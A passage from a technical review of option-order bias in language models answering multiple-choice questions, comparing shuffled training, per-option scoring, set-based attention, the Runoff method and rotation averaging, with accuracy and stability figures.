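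*Maya a1* separates the effect of shuffling options from that of extra training. It studies Laya, a small decision model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Reordering the options changed Laya's answer to 25.8% of questions before further training, 7.2% after training on 2,818 examples with shuffled options, and 11.4% after training on the same examples without shuffling. More than three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the extra training rather than the shuffling. Accuracy rose from 69% to about 86% in both cases, which by itself left fewer answers to change. UniverSLU's stability may likewise come more from its high accuracy than from its shuffled lists.

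*Maya a1* tested a shuffle-trained model on 12-option questions in six orders and found that reordering changed 5.9% of its answers. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) tested the same model with 24 orders and found changes on 11%. A Turkish decision model trained on shuffled options did better in *ufakzeka-karar* (Teke, 2026), but reordering still changed 2.3 to 2.8% of its answers. Shuffling is worth doing because it takes almost no extra work, but these results don't support relying on it to make answers completely independent of option order.

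### Models that can't use the order

A model can't favour options by position if it isn't given their order. The simplest such design gives the model one option at a time, with the question and the input, and compares the scores. Teke's released model scores each option separately and was about as accurate as the version trained on shuffled lists.

Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, compared scoring each option separately with reading the whole list together. Reordering the options changed 12 to 23% of the answers from the whole-list models and none from the model that scored options separately. Separate scoring required 5 to 13 times as many passes through the model. In a controlled test, it was more accurate on a scale that corrects for guessing, by 5.8 points after the same number of training steps and by 2.8 points with roughly equal training compute. This advantage appeared only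 when both versions started from a model that had already learned to judge one candidate at a time. When both started from an ordinary encoder, they did equally well.

Separate scoring is a disadvantage when the correct answer depends on the other options. "None of the above" is correct only if every other option is wrong, which a model can't determine when the other options aren't in its input. Choosing the best of several partly correct answers is also harder without comparing them.

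A model can compare options without using their order if it treats them as a set. Attention combines information as a weighted sum, which is the same in any order, so the model learns the order from position numbers attached to the tokens. Laya's last two layers compare the options without these numbers, so order affects its answers only through the earlier layers. Its developers wrote an alternative layout that gives every option the same position numbers in those earlier layers and hides the options from one another. After training with this layout, only 0.5% of answers in *Maya a1* changed when the options were reordered, and accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 86.3% for shuffled training. In the test with 24 orders, no answers changed. The loss in accuracy was small, but these questions mostly involve sorting short texts into categories, where comparing options may matter little.

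Some applications may require more than independence from order. An (2026), in *Prism-1*, wants the odds between two options to stay the same when someone adds a third. A theorem by R. Duncan Luce shows that this is possible only if the probabilities have the form

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{s(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{s(o')}},$$

where each score $s(o)$ depends on that option alone. A model that compares options as a set doesn't satisfy this condition. In An's tests, adding one irrelevant option to such models moved 2 to 10 points of probability among the options already in the list. The stricter condition prevents someone from steering the answer by adding an option that declares another one correct. It also rules out a sensible treatment of "none of the above", whose score ought to depend on what else is in the list.

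Huang and colleagues combine separate scoring with comparison in a method called Runoff, which works with existing models:

1. Ask about each option alone and take the log odds of "yes" against "no" as its score.
2. Convert the scores to probabilities and keep the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the total and has at least three members.
3. Rank this shortlist by score and have the model choose from it in every rotation of that ranking.
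4. Average the logarithms of the probabilities and pick the winner.

The starting order comes from the scores, so the user's order has no influence at any step. For 69 options and a shortlist of three, the model reads 69 options one at a time and nine in the comparisons, 78 in total, compared with 4,761 for full rotation. Runoff was three to four times as fast as full rotation with 20 options, but no faster with three to six.

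Under Runoff, shuffling the options changed none of the answers from Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma 4 12B or GPT-6 Luna. Shuffling changed 13.2% of GPT-6 Luna's answers when it chose from the whole list, and 6.6% after averaging over rotations. With two other commercial models, 0.9% and 1.4% of answers still changed under Runoff, because those models sometimes answer identical requests differently.

Runoff's main weakness is on reasoning questions. The correct answer may look unconvincing until the model compares it with the alternatives, and the model can't choose an answer that was left off the shortlist. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma's accuracy was 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with full rotation.

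### Extra orders or more precise parameters

People who run a model on their own computer can spend a limited budget on more option orders or on storing the parameters more precisely. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan and colleagues compared these uses for their two Qwen3 models. They measured cost by the amount of parameter data the computer has to read, counting one pass with 16-bit parameters as 1. A pass with 6-bit parameters costs 0.39 and one with 4-bit parameters 0.27. The table shows the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model:

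| Bits per parameter | Accuracy, one order (%) | Cost | Accuracy, four rotations (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 49.4 | 1.00 | 54.8 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 51.2 | 0.39 | 55.9 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 35.1 | 0.27 | 47.8 | 1.06 |

Averaging helped the 4-bit model most, adding 12.6 points, but it still did worse than a single pass of the 6-bit model, which took less than half the compute. The 6-bit model scored slightly higher than the 16-bit model, but this may be due to chance. Khan and colleagues recommend using 6-bit parameters and averaging over as many option orders as the remaining compute allows, up to four. Their compression method was the simplest available, and a better one would probably make the 4-bit model more competitive.

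These models' answers still depended on option order after averaging. Khan and colleagues compared the average over four rotations of the options with the average over the rotations of the reversed list, and the two gave different answers on 19% of questions for the smaller 16-bit model and 15% for the larger.

A similar choice is whether to sample answers in different orders or repeatedly in the same one. *GYROval* cites an experiment by Peiyi Wang and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged pairs of replies. Splitting the samples between the two possible orders gave 62.5% agreement with human judgements, compared with 60.9% for the same price when all samples used one order. For ChatGPT, the gain was 3.1 points. These small differences favour reordering, which can cancel a preference for one position that would persist if the order stayed the same.

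### Effects on accuracy

Averaging over rotations often raises accuracy, because it corrects answers on which a preference for a label or position outweighed the content. Zheng and colleagues measured the average change over 20 models:

| Remedy | Prompts per question | MMLU (points) | ARC-Challenge (points) | CommonsenseQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rotations | 4 or 5 | +4.9 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
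| PriDe with a 5% sample | 1.15 or 1.2 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| Removing the labels | 1 | −2.1 | −2.9 | −7.0 |

Removing the labels made the model choose more evenly among the options but lowered its accuracy, probably because it then had to compare the probabilities of whole answers. But with five worked examples in the prompt, removing the labels raised average accuracy on all three benchmarks.

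Rotations also raised accuracy on both of Zhang and colleagues' 20-option tasks, by 7.2 and 5.9 points, and did so for all 11 models. They made no measurable difference on a benchmark of practical decisions. In *Maya a1*, a vote over several orders raised the original Laya's accuracy from 69.1% to 69.7% but took four times as much computation. In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan and colleagues averaged over ten orders and found no gain distinguishable from chance. Removing a model's preferences improves accuracy little when they rarely determine its answers.

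The other remedies mainly affect bias and stability. In *Maya a1*, shuffling the training lists left accuracy essentially unchanged when the training examples were the same. With Qwen3-8B, Runoff averaged 65.8% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.5% for a single prompt and 66.8% for full rotation. With Gemma, it averaged 72.2%, compared with 73.0% for a single prompt, so complete invariance slightly reduced accuracy there.

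Methods that make answers more stable can make wrong answers more consistent. In Ok and colleagues' comparison, the reversal method raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every rotation by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of these new cases, the model chose the option it had already chosen most often. PriDe raised accuracy by only 0.5 points and the share of consistently wrong answers by 0.3 points.
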